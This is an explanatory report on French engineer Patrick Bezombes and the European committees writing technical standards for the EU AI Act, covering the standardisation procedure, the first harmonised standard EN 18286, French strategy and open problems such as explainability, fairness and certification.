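# Patrick Bezombes and European standards for the EU AI Act

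## Who Patrick Bezombes is and how the AI Act relies on standards

Patrick Bezombes is a French engineer and retired general officer who works on technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). He has chaired the AI committee of AFNOR, the French national standards body, and has been vice-chair of JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. The Act has been in force since August 2024. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

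Most of those requirements are general. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure or test method. The EU's legislators left much of that detail to standards committees, and a company that follows the right standards gains a legal advantage. Some experts therefore expect the real rule-making to happen in the committees, as Gornet and Maxwell note in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024). This makes the work of a committee officer like Bezombes important to anyone who builds or uses AI in Europe.

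### Career and posts

In October 2019 Bezombes described his career in slides for StandICT, an EU-funded programme that helps European experts pay to take part in standards work. He listed degrees in automation and in perception systems and robotics. As an officer he had worked on procurement and technical policy for sensors and had written the French military doctrine for the use of AI. He also described himself as "key" in promoting an ethics committee for the French armed forces, whose remit was to include AI. By 2019 he was an AI consultant and supported the French administration on AI. He argued for a national and European strategy on AI standards and for ethics governance inside organisations.

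In October 2019, Bezombes chaired the AFNOR committee and a French working group on the "governance of ethics" in organisations. He also co-led the CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on AI, which drew up a European road map. He headed the French delegation to SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, and was organising its meeting planned for Versailles in April 2020.

Much of his contribution was on terminology. He worked on definitions of autonomy and automation, and on a functional view of AI, for SC 42's terminology group. He also worked on the concept of oversight for its governance group, and was still working on terms such as "autonomous decision", "controllability" and "delegation". He was the editor of and main contributor to the first version of the French ethics-governance standard, which France intended to propose internationally.

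In the same slides, Bezombes wrote that travel and accommodation were a constant struggle and that without StandICT he "simply wouldn't have done it". An independent expert with no employer to cover these expenses needs another source of funding. One consultant's thanks to a funder is weak evidence about the whole system, but it fits what is known about who takes part. Industry is the largest group of stakeholders in ISO, the main international standards body, and Gornet and Maxwell point out that companies can steer its choices towards what they prefer.

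The European Commission and the standards bodies moved from the Focus Group to a permanent committee in 2021, when CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21. Bezombes's *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2022), a talk he gave on 20 October, lists him as the committee's vice-chair on its title slide. The latest dated evidence that he held the post is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), dated 5 February, which names Sebastian Hallensleben as chair, Kim Skov Hilding as secretary and Bezombes as vice-chair. It also lists him as convenor, or leader, of Working Group 1, the committee's Strategic Advisory Group.

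It is unclear whether he still holds either position in December 2026. An undated StandICT.eu page, *CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence WG1 Strategic Advisory Group*, still listed him as convenor in July 2026, but StandICT may not have updated it. There is no comparable recent evidence on whether he still chairs the AFNOR committee. Another undated StandICT.eu page, *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, lists him as "convenor" for a draft standard on bias in AI systems. His exact role in that draft is uncertain, because convenors normally lead working groups, while project editors look after individual documents.

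### The standards bodies

CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. A third European body, ETSI, covers telecommunications. None of the three is an EU institution.

Experts normally enter standards work through a national body, which in France is AFNOR. According to Gornet and Maxwell, the expert's institution pays the membership fee, and the expert can then ask to join European or international working groups. French work on AI standards has an openly national purpose as well as a technical one. Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, says its aims include greater influence for standards that matter to France and more involvement of small firms, start-ups and researchers.

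Each national member of a CEN technical committee has a vote and can send up to three delegates, according to training slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026). The European Commission, ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission and European associations attend as observers and cannot vote. The committee appoints its chair. A vice-chair of JTC 21 can thus shape strategy and help delegations agree, but cannot decide what a standard contains.

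JTC 21 writes standards in support of EU law, considers which international standards Europe should adopt, and addresses the needs of the European market and society. In early 2024 the committee had five working groups: Bezombes's advisory group and groups on operational aspects, engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity. The committee is still active and held its fifteenth plenary meeting in Winterthur, Switzerland, from 6 to 9 October 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC.

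JTC 21's international counterpart is SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. Formal agreements let the European bodies adopt international standards. In 2024, about a third of CEN's publications came from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's came from IEC, according to Gornet and Maxwell. By February 2024, JTC 21 had adopted two SC 42 documents, one on AI concepts and terminology and one describing a framework for systems that use machine learning. For standards that support the AI Act, the Commission has said that CEN and CENELEC should build on an international text only where they can ensure that it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

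### From the law to the presumption of conformity

The AI Act follows a model the EU has long used for products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Legislators set the goals, called essential requirements, and standards bodies work out how to reach them. A product that meets the requirements can carry the CE mark and circulate freely in the EU.

Once the law is in place, the Commission sends the standards bodies a formal order called a standardisation request. CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a training course for committee officers, explains how this works. The Commission consults interested parties on a draft, and CEN and CENELEC can raise objections at that stage. They can then accept or refuse the request but cannot attach conditions, and if they accept, they must deliver on time. Each request has an expiry date, after which they have no legal framework for offering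 standards under it. The Commission issued its first request for AI in May 2023. To reflect the Act's final text and set a new deadline, it replaced that request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which expires on 28 February 2027.

Experts in the committee's working groups then write a draft by consensus. Under the ISO and IEC definition, which the British standards body BSI (2023) reproduces, consensus requires the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned, but not unanimity. A large group that keeps objecting on a point of substance can therefore block a text, but a single expert cannot.

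National bodies and recognised outside organisations then comment on the draft in a public enquiry. The committee revises the text, and the national members hold a formal vote. Every standard meant to support EU law must include an annex, Annex Z, with a table that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. If the standard covers only part of an article, the drafters must say so in the annex. Where the standard's definitions differ from the Act's, the Act's prevail.

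A successful vote produces a European standard, but the standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Before publishing it, the Commission assesses whether the text answers the request and satisfies the requirements it is meant to cover. After publication, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The procedure rests on a 2012 regulation on standardisation. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed replacing that regulation, as CEN-CENELEC reported the same day.

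Without the presumption, a provider must show by other means that its own technical solution satisfies the law, which is usually harder. Applying harmonised standards also allows providers of certain high-risk systems to carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body, under Article 43 of the Act. Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, but Gornet and Maxwell consider them close to obligatory for a firm that wants to stay competitive. They cite a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law.

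The two also doubt that the product-standards model can cover everything in the Act. Such standards deal with hazards that engineers can test for, but the AI Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights. Whether a system has violated someone's rights depends on context and is ultimately for a judge to decide. This objection is stronger for a standard on bias than for one on keeping logs.

### The ten subjects of the request

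In the 2025 request the Commission listed ten subjects and tied them to articles of the Act:

1. Risk management (Article 9): a continuous process for finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life.
2. Data governance and quality (Article 10): how providers choose, check and manage the datasets they use to build a system.
3. Record keeping (Article 12): logs that the system produces as it runs, so that people can later trace what happened.
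4. Transparency (Article 13): the information that a provider must give to the organisations that use the system.
5. Human oversight (Article 14): ways for people to supervise the system and to intervene or stop it.
6. Accuracy (Article 15): how well the system performs the task for which its provider designed it, and how to measure and declare that.
7. Robustness (Article 15): whether performance holds up under errors, faults and unexpected conditions.
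8. Cybersecurity (Article 15): protection against people who try to manipulate the system or exploit its weaknesses.
9. Quality management (Article 17): the provider's internal procedures, including monitoring after the system is on the market.
10. Conformity assessment (Article 43): procedures for checking a system and its provider's quality management, whether the provider or an outside body does the checking.

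"Accuracy" has a broader meaning here than in statistics, where it is one of several possible measures of performance. The European Commission warned the drafters not to confuse the two meanings. Technical documentation, which Article 11 requires, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management.

In February 2024 CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 expected a revised request to add sustainability and generative AI, but the 2025 version kept the original list of ten. That list covers only high-risk systems. The Commission had issued no request for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The Commission directs developers of these models to a code of practice, which does not bring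 a presumption of conformity.

### Article 17, from legal duty to standard

Quality management was the first of the ten subjects to complete the whole procedure. A quality management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and written procedures that an organisation uses to control its own work. Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one, covering areas including risk management, documentation and validation. As BSI notes, the Act does not define such a system in detail, so a provider reading only Article 17 would have to work out much of it for itself.

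The Commission therefore asked for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of the article. JTC 21 responded with the draft prEN 18286, where "prEN" marks a European standard not yet approved. The draft went out to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the draft's project leader, Smith, counted 17 partner and liaison organisations that could comment alongside national bodies, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC had experts involved from the beginning.

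The formal vote on the standard closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the text as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July. The standard contains requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17 in particular.

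EN 18286 gained the legal effect JTC 21 intended on 14 October 2026, three months after it was published, when the Commission's decision placing its reference in the Official Journal began to apply. The other standards were still in development a week later, when the European Parliament updated its briefing. A provider that follows EN 18286 can rely on it for quality management, but must still find other ways to show that the AI system itself meets Articles 9 to 15.

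## The European road map and the French strategy, 2019 to 2022

CEN and CENELEC began preparing for AI standards more than two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In September 2018 they held a one-day workshop in Brussels on how standards could help consumers and manufacturers adopt trustworthy AI, according to Digital Watch's *Stakeholder Workshop* (2018). The European Commission dates the creation of their Focus Group on AI to December 2018. In the conference slides *AI and Cybersecurity*, Bezombes (2021) dates its launch to 2019, which is probably when it started work.

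CEN and CENELEC came late to AI standards. IEEE (a professional association of engineers), ISO and IEC, ETSI, and ITU-T (the standards arm of the United Nations telecoms agency) had already worked on them for several years, according to *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC asked the Focus Group to produce a road map for Europe. This risked adding to the confusion, and in February 2021 Bezombes still listed fragmentation, with "a trend to proliferation and overlapping", among the main challenges.

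### The Focus Group and its two texts

France's AFNOR convened the Focus Group jointly with the German standards body DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE, according to slides by DIN (2019). Bezombes was co-convenor on the French side. The German national committee that followed SC 42 also followed the Focus Group, agreed a German position on the work of both, and proposed new subjects for standards.

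The group produced two main texts in 2020, the Road Map and a response to a Commission White Paper. Both are collective documents, so they are weak evidence of Bezombes's views on any particular point. His own views appear in his slides and in a few comments to the press.

The Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, set out options for a future law. In their response that June, the experts asked for a permanent joint committee on AI and for funding to help European specialists take part in standards work. Both requests concerned Europe's capacity to write the standards such a law would rely on. In 2020, CEN and CENELEC had no committee to write them.

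The Road Map followed in September 2020. It set out a vision for European standards on AI, surveyed existing work at IEEE, ETSI, ISO/IEC, ITU-T and CEN-CENELEC, and collected 29 use cases. Comparing the survey with the use cases can show where an application needs a standard that nobody is writing. The Road Map also ranked priority themes, including data quality, bias and quality management, and recommended a permanent committee.

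Five months later, Bezombes presented slides with his own outline of what that committee should cover: terminology, technical questions, societal and ethical questions, the governance of AI and data, and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together). He added "Securing AI and data" with a question mark. He also wanted highly competent European third parties to handle certification, and noted that someone still had to align the coming regulation with the standards work. He expected most SC 42 standards to form the basis of European ones.

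### What came of the recommendations

CEN and CENELEC carried out the main recommendation within six months of the Road Map by announcing JTC 21 on 3 March 2021. They based the decision on the White Paper response and Germany's national road map for AI standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *New Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On 21 April, the day the Commission proposed the AI Act, CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards support the EU ambitions on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) assigned the committee to implement both the response and the Focus Group's Road Map. Danish Standards took on the secretariat, although two other countries had convened the Focus Group.

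The new committee's remit was close to what Bezombes had outlined in February, and included data related to AI and advice to other technical committees whose work involved AI. Cybersecurity took longer. In slides from 2024, Danish Standards still marked JTC 21's working group on it as new, three years after Bezombes had put a question mark next to the topic.

Progress on the Road Map's themes has been uneven:

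- On data quality, JTC 21 published a technical report in 2024 on data governance and quality in the European context, which Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists among its finished work. A technical report gives information and does not set requirements.
- On bias, the committee was still drafting prEN 18283 in October 2026.
- On quality management, it completed EN 18286, the only one of the three texts with legal effect under the Act.

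The committee's total output looks larger. According to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), it had published 11 documents by its May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, Norway, which drew more than 160 participants. A year later, iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* gave a total of 24. But these totals include technical reports and specifications, so they are a poor measure of the committee's progress on the standards that companies need for the AI Act.

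The request for funding also had a result, though the Focus Group was not solely responsible for it. StandICT.eu's *Following the Fellows* reports that the StandICT 2023 programme set aside €3 million for this purpose. An earlier round of StandICT was already funding Bezombes's work in 2019, before the response was written. The EU has continued this kind of support. A European Commission funding call for 2027 offers money for experts, especially those from small firms, research and civil society, and lists European "tech sovereignty" among its goals.

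### The French strategy

In 2019 Bezombes had argued for a national strategy on AI standards as well as a European one. The French strategy came out of a Grand Défi ("grand challenge"), one of a series of state programmes for technologies the government considers strategic. This programme aimed to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable, particularly in critical uses such as aircraft and autonomous cars. The General Secretariat for Investment (SGPI), which manages the state's investment programmes, ran it. A research and industry consortium called Confiance.ai developed tools and methods, and AFNOR was responsible for the work on standards. The government committed €1.2 million to that work, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI.

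AFNOR published the strategy between the summer of 2021, when it consulted 260 French organisations for it, and 25 April 2022, when ActuIA described it as recent. It most likely appeared in early 2022. Hub France IA gives March 2021, but this cannot be right because the consultation had not yet taken place.

AFNOR chose six priorities. Four of them correspond closely to subjects that the Commission later put in its standardisation request:

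| AFNOR's priority | What it involved | Closest subjects in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Definitions, technical requirements and measures for security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness | Transparency, robustness, cybersecurity |
| Governance and management | Risk analysis, and systems for managing quality and risk | Risk management, quality management |
| Oversight and reporting | Human control, the reporting of serious incidents, and audits after accidents | Human oversight |
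| Certification bodies | Staff, methods and tools capable of assessing AI | Conformity assessment |
| Digital tools | Simulations for training, testing and auditing AI systems | None |
| Access to standards | Making standards easier to find and use | None |

The overlap does not prove French influence. The Commission's proposal for the Act, published in April 2021 before AFNOR's consultation, already contained the main requirements. ActuIA claims that the Grand Défi "served as the technical framework" for that proposal, but gives no evidence.

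Some of the priorities resemble points Bezombes had already made. In February 2021 he called for competent certification bodies and listed simulation as a tool for designing, validating and certifying AI systems, and for investigating accidents. The resemblance is unsurprising because he chaired the AFNOR committee, but it does not show who wrote which part of the strategy.

AFNOR thought that two international standards, ISO 42001 on AI management and ISO 23894 on AI risks, could become harmonised European standards. This has not happened, and for quality management JTC 21 instead wrote EN 18286 specifically for the Act.

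About 300 experts contributed to the German road map, and its leaders handed it to the federal government on 30 November 2020, according to DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC could therefore use it when they founded JTC 21, but the French strategy wasn't ready by then. France influenced that stage through the Focus Group, and its own strategy could only affect the new committee's later work.

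### Digital sovereignty and national interest

One of Bezombes's February 2021 slides was about digital sovereignty, broadly the ability of a state or the EU to control its own digital affairs. He wrote that it might lead to new sets of standards on digital identity, ownership, law enforcement, jurisdiction and territory. He wanted the idea to be better understood so that standards bodies could anticipate what it would require of them. He also wanted to tackle it at European level "to avoid national bias", but did not define that phrase on the slide.

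Seven weeks later AFNOR presented *Digital Territoriality*, a paper on one item from that list. AFNOR's committees on AI and cybersecurity produced it jointly, and ActuIA named their chairs, Bezombes and François Zamora, among the contributors. The paper starts from the problem that sovereignty traditionally depends on a territory, while cyberspace has no obvious borders. It was meant to lay the groundwork for a legal and technical definition of digital territory and to contribute to a doctrine of cyber defence. Its stated purpose was to develop principles for managing digital risk that would "guarantee French digital sovereignty, strategic autonomy and resilience".

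This is hard to reconcile with the slide if "national bias" means designing rules around the interests of one country. But the two aims are partly compatible, since a government can want common European rules and still try to write as many of them as possible. Bezombes worked at both the French and European levels, and neither the slide nor ActuIA's article shows how he weighed the two aims. The slide and the paper also had different audiences, as he showed the slide at a European conference as co-chair of a European group, while the paper came from a national body.

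French institutions have been open about wanting influence. Hub France IA described participation in the committees as a way to "defend our interests" and to shape what would in practice become legal requirements. When the government and AFNOR signed an agreement on standards in September 2023, Bruno Bonnell, the head of the SGPI, called standards "an essential tool of sovereignty", according to the Direction générale des Entreprises' *France 2030* (2023). The French government's *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) counts France's influence on the European standards agenda among its successes, citing the circular economy and critical raw materials as examples.

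In AI, France had some influence but did not dominate. By 2024 it was leading European projects on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and on a catalogue of risks, according to Hub France IA. Bezombes ran JTC 21's advisory group, and AFNOR held a working-group secretariat. Danish Standards held three of those secretariats as well as the committee's own. Secretariats organise the work and do not decide the text, but they are a form of influence, and Denmark had more of them than France, a much larger country.

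### The missing small firms

France also had trouble getting its own companies to take part. According to AFNOR's strategy, many of them, especially start-ups and small and medium-sized firms, did not understand why standards mattered. They worried about regulation but showed little interest in the standards that would explain how to comply with it.

In his only direct press quotation from this period, Bezombes told companies, "The contribution is not reserved for large groups, quite the contrary," according to ActuIA's English version. He called start-ups and smaller firms an essential part of the field and urged them to give their point of view, because the committees' choices would affect the core of their business.

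AFNOR had already begun recruiting them. In December 2021 it announced a partnership with the SGPI and France Digitale, an association of more than 1,800 start-ups and investors. The partnership brought France Digitale into the standards committees, which had included very few start-ups, according to ActuIA. Maya Noël, the association's managing director, warned that the new rules and standards would add costs and place a considerable burden on the smallest companies. France Digitale is now a permanent member of AFNOR's AI committee and belongs to a CEN-CENELEC group that represents start-ups and smaller firms, according to its *Our work on standardisation*.

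This gives small firms a representative, but it does not bring their own engineers into the meetings. To reach more of these firms directly, AFNOR and Hub France IA started a 16-month project in October 2022. They held a launch meeting and eight online workshops on subjects such as risk, ethics and the environmental cost of AI. Attendance ranged from 10 to 46 and totaled 251. The total counts people once for each session they attended, and Hub France IA does not break it down by company size.

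The organisers rated how well prepared the participants were. Companies that use AI knew too little about the regulation and nothing about the standards. Hub France IA did not consider their ignorance of the standards a serious failing, since users come at the end of the chain and do not design the systems. Companies that supply AI did better and scored "high" on awareness of bias, which they already had a technical reason to reduce because it affects a model's performance.

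Suppliers worried most about cost. They expected to need the standards to show that they complied with the Act, and thought small firms would struggle to buy them and put them into practice. Even finding out which standards applied was an obstacle. Participants also feared gaps and duplication between horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every sector, and vertical ones, which apply to a single industry. Start-ups and smaller firms in particular had not set aside the resources to follow the standards work, and Hub France IA predicted a bottleneck once the law arrived.

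The organisers recommended a catalogue of AI risks, a guide to which standards suit which systems, and criteria for trustworthy AI that start-ups could realistically apply. They also asked for a document explaining how the Act's data rules fit with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Most of this would help small firms use standards written by others, but it would do less to bring them into the committees, since they would still have to find the time and money to take part.

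## What makes AI hard to standardise, and when Europe should write its own standards, 2021 to 2024

Small firms struggled to follow the standards work, and the engineers on the committees faced other difficulties. Bezombes listed many of these in three conference talks between February 2021 and May 2023. The first talk dealt mostly with the technology, and the other two with the sectors, auditors and laws around it.

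### Robustness, explainability and fairness

The first problem Bezombes listed in February 2021 was the robustness of neural networks, AI models that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. A network that does well on its test data can fail when conditions change. In the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) reports one standards expert's example of a self-driving car that behaves completely differently in sun and in rain.

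By February 2024 CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 was adopting two international documents on the subject, according to slides that Hallensleben, Hilding and Bezombes presented for the committee. One covers formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a defined range. The other covers statistical methods, which estimate how often the network fails from a sample of tests. Neither method removes the difficulty with rain, because a proof holds only for the range of inputs the engineers defined, and a sample can miss the conditions that matter.

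Bezombes noted that explainability needed more research. If a bank's neural network refuses someone a loan, for example, it does so by combining thousands of numbers, and usually none of them corresponds to a reason such as "income too low". Other software can suggest a reason afterwards, but it is hard to check whether that reason drove the result. A standard that required explanations would need a test to distinguish accurate explanations from those that merely sound convincing.

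He asked of fairness, "How to specify and assess?", and added that it had regional characteristics. Fairness has many technical definitions, some of which conflict. Gornet and Maxwell cite COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. It was fair by one measure, but critics said it penalised African Americans by another.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose that, in two groups of 100 people, 50 from group A and 20 from group B go on to reoffend. In both groups, the software flags 80% of those who reoffend and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't, so its error rates are equal. In group A it flags 50 people, of whom 40 reoffend, so a flag is right 80% of the time. In group B it flags 32 people, of whom 16 reoffend, so a flag is right only half the time. As long as the software makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different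 rates, its developers can make the flags equally reliable only by accepting unequal error rates. Anyone who prescribed one of these measures in a standard would therefore be choosing which kind of unfairness to allow.

### Certifying systems in open environments

Bezombes also listed the certification of safety-critical systems that operate in open environments. For many products, a laboratory can apply a fixed test, such as heating a fire door to a set temperature and timing how long it holds. Gornet and Maxwell consider such thresholds nearly impossible to set for AI today, because the result depends so heavily on the situation and the training data. A car on a public road will also meet situations that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

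He suggested using simulation for certification. A simulated car can drive through thousands of rainy junctions without endangering anyone. But the simulation needs a "digital twin" (a software copy) of the AI system and a model of its operating environment, and he put a question mark next to the certification of each. If simulated rain affects the car's cameras differently from real rain, the car can pass every test and still fail on the road. Certifiers would therefore have to check the simulator as well as the car.

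### Different terms, scarce auditors and overlapping laws

In October 2022 Bezombes described a proliferation of standards "without terminology and concepts alignment". Aviation, car-making and health had their own committees and rules. Two specialists could both call a system low-risk and mean different things, because even "risk" has more than one definition. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as medical device engineers do. ISO's general guidance defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which could include a company's sales targets.

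The same talk listed the competence of testing, audit and certification bodies as a challenge, both for AI systems and for AI management systems. The two require different skills, because assessing an AI system involves testing a model and its data, while auditing a management system involves examining an organisation's procedures and responsibilities. *Mind the gap in standardisation of cybersecurity for artificial intelligence*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, similarly concluded that standards on the tools and competences for conformity assessment might need further work.

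Bezombes returned to certification in May 2023, when he spoke at an ENISA conference in a session on the challenges of certifying the cybersecurity of AI, as ENISA's *Agenda & presentation slides* (2023) shows. The challenges he listed this time were overlapping laws, requirements that serve several purposes, and the number of management systems a company might have to run at once.

A medical device that contains AI can face all three problems. In slides for ENISA, Pascu drew the cybersecurity requirements for such a case from both the AI Act and EU medical device law. The device's logs may serve quality, safety and cybersecurity, because they help engineers trace faults and detect intruders. They may also contain patients' data, and privacy is a reason to keep less of it. If a different committee deals with each purpose, the manufacturer could receive conflicting instructions about the same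 log. The manufacturer may also have one management system for medical quality and another for information security before it adds one for AI.

### A horizontal base with vertical additions

Bezombes proposed writing a common set of horizontal standards and letting each sector add what it needs. At a Commission workshop in February 2022, he called for a cross-sector approach, warned against working in silos and asked for as few standards as possible, according to StandICT.eu's *Workshop "Horizontal/Vertical Standardisation for AI"* (2022).

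That October he set out how to divide the work between horizontal and vertical standards. Horizontal standards would cover terminology, technical frameworks for AI components, and a general method for managing risk, with a catalogue of common risks. Vertical standards would cover the domain in which a system operates, its particular risks, its technical requirements, and the schemes for assessing its conformity.

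He gave explainability as an example. The concept is the same in every domain, but the level of explainability required depends on the context. A horizontal standard could define it as a system's ability to show people, in terms they can understand, which factors most influenced a result. It could also describe ways to measure this. The vertical layer would then look quite different for a medical device and a recruitment tool:

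- **Software that looks for tumours in scans.** A radiologist needs to see which part of the image led to the warning and how certain the software is, quickly enough to compare this with their own reading. The main danger is a missed tumour or unnecessary treatment. A vertical standard might therefore require the software to mark the suspicious area and state the types of patient for whom it is less reliable.
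- **Software that ranks job applicants.** A recruiter needs to know which parts of an application raised or lowered its rank. The main danger is discrimination, for example if the software marks down career breaks and so disadvantages mothers. A vertical standard might require the reasons for each ranking in a form that a rejected applicant could challenge, along with a check for factors that stand in for sex or age.

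By February 2024 this approach was part of JTC 21's stated principles. Hallensleben, Hilding and Bezombes said in a presentation that vertical standards should build on horizontal ones and add only what is specific to a sector or technology. On the same slide, they said vertical standards should follow the terminology of their own sector's legislation. These two principles conflict where that terminology differs from the horizontal vocabulary, and the presenters proposed that committees cooperate to resolve this.

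The plan also depends on somebody writing the vertical standards. Medical devices have long had their own product law, specialist committees and auditors. Recruitment software has nothing comparable, so its developers may have only the horizontal standards to work from.

Gornet (2024), in *Too broad to handle*, proposes focusing the standards on vertical sectors. The AI Act sorts high-risk systems by area of use but places the same obligations on all of them. Gornet argues that this forces the standards to stay general, because technical requirements are too difficult to define without a context. Bezombes also wanted vertical standards, so the disagreement is mainly about which standards should contain the demanding requirements. The tumour and recruitment cases support Gornet on this point, since a definition of explainability that fits both gives neither developer much guidance on what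 they must build.

JTC 21 began with a very horizontal design. According to Gornet, it planned to cover all ten subjects of the Commission's request in a single "AI trustworthiness framework", partly so that small companies would not have to read dozens of documents. Its standards remained horizontal, but it did not keep to one document. By July 2026 there were five other standards or drafts alongside EN 18286, according to *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a webinar by BSI staff (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026).

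### When Europe should write its own

In 2021 Bezombes expected Europe to endorse most of SC 42's standards, with possible European initiatives on safety, ethics and sovereignty. By October 2022 he had a more explicit rule, which was to use ISO/IEC standards as much as possible "as long as it fits requirements". He listed the European needs that could justify a homegrown standard:

- EU values and principles
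- the AI Act and its timetable
- risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with the environment as a possible addition
- a strong horizontal approach that connects with the sectors

He also wanted the results to suit innovation and small firms. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), dated seven months earlier, already included the rule that the committee should avoid duplicating international work, with a similar list of exceptions.

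JTC 21 could adopt an international standard, either unchanged, as it did with SC 42's terminology, or adapted to European needs. It could develop a standard jointly with the international committee, as it was doing in early 2024 for logging and for the accuracy of systems that process language. Or it could write its own, as it chose to do for the trustworthiness framework, risk management and data governance.

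The timetable could be a reason to choose any of these routes. Adopting a finished text is usually fastest, and the February 2024 slides recommended it as a way to finish in two years instead of the usual three to five. Joint development avoids two competing standards, but both sides have to vote and agree, and one of Gornet's interviewees complained about how long this took. If the international text is late or unsuitable, writing a European one may be the only way to meet the deadline.

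The choice of route also affects who can take part. Gornet and Maxwell point out that consumer groups, trade unions and small-business associations have no official right to participate in ISO and IEC work. But some of them can join JTC 21 directly, which makes the homegrown route more attractive for subjects that involve fundamental rights.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Quality management is a good test of the rule. Bezombes's October 2022 slides listed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, among the standards JTC 21 was considering for harmonisation. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI Act was final then, so nobody could yet compare the two. By May 2024, according to ETUC, JTC 21 had proposed its own quality management standard, which became EN 18286.

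Both standards deal with how an organisation runs itself, but they answer different questions. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 asks whether the organisation governs its AI responsibly. With EN 18286, the auditor asks whether the provider's procedures keep each of a defined set of AI systems in line with the Act, from its design to its retirement. Naderi and colleagues compared the two with the duties in Article 17:

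| What Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Not covered | Covered |
| Design, testing and validation of each AI system | General requirements for the organisation's processes, with optional controls | Requirements for each system |
| Procedures for managing data | Optional controls | Required procedures |
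| Monitoring a system after sale | Review of the organisation's own performance | Monitoring of the system |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not covered | Covered |
| Communicating with authorities | Not covered | Covered |

The optional controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are a particular problem because an organisation selects those that suit its risks and can justify leaving others out, whereas a provider cannot opt out of a legal duty. If an update caused a recruitment tool to start rejecting qualified women, a company with ISO/IEC 42001 certification might well discover this in an internal review, but the standard would not give it the Act's procedure for reporting a serious incident to the authorities.

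The two standards also use different definitions of quality. ISO's general vocabulary defines it by how well something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties, while EN 18286 defines it by regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruitment tool could satisfy every employer who buys it and still fail the EN 18286 definition because of how it treats applicants.

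ISO/IEC 42001 was still useful, however. Naderi and colleagues found a high overlap on leadership, planning, staff competence, documentation and internal review, so a company that already uses it has much of the organisational structure it needs. This is their own assessment, and BSI sells certification and training for AI standards. But the October 2025 draft of the standard, hosted by iTeh Standards, supports their finding with an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The draft also lets providers build its requirements into an existing quality system, such as a medical device maker's, which partly answers Bezombes's concern about running several systems side by side.

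The rule therefore worked reasonably well here. ISO/IEC 42001 was a sensible candidate in 2022, but it did not fit the Act that legislators eventually passed. JTC 21 had a similar problem with risk management. One of Gornet's interviewees said the Commission had warned the committee that ISO/IEC 42001 alone would not satisfy Article 9 either.

### Can standards deal with fundamental rights?

Bezombes gave fundamental rights as one reason to write European standards. Some critics doubt that standards bodies should make decisions about rights at all. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) argues that these bodies appear to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to do so.

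Choices that seem technical can hide decisions about rights. Gornet and Maxwell give the example of facial recognition, where the US standards agency NIST has examined several ways to compare error rates between groups of people. One compares the groups with the best and worst results, but a slight change in the test can alter the score completely. Another averages the results across all groups. This is more stable, but a system that works very badly for one group and very well for the rest can score the same as one that works adequately for everyone. If the police use that system, people in the group it works badly for may face more false accusations. An engineer could choose the average for its stability without intending to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

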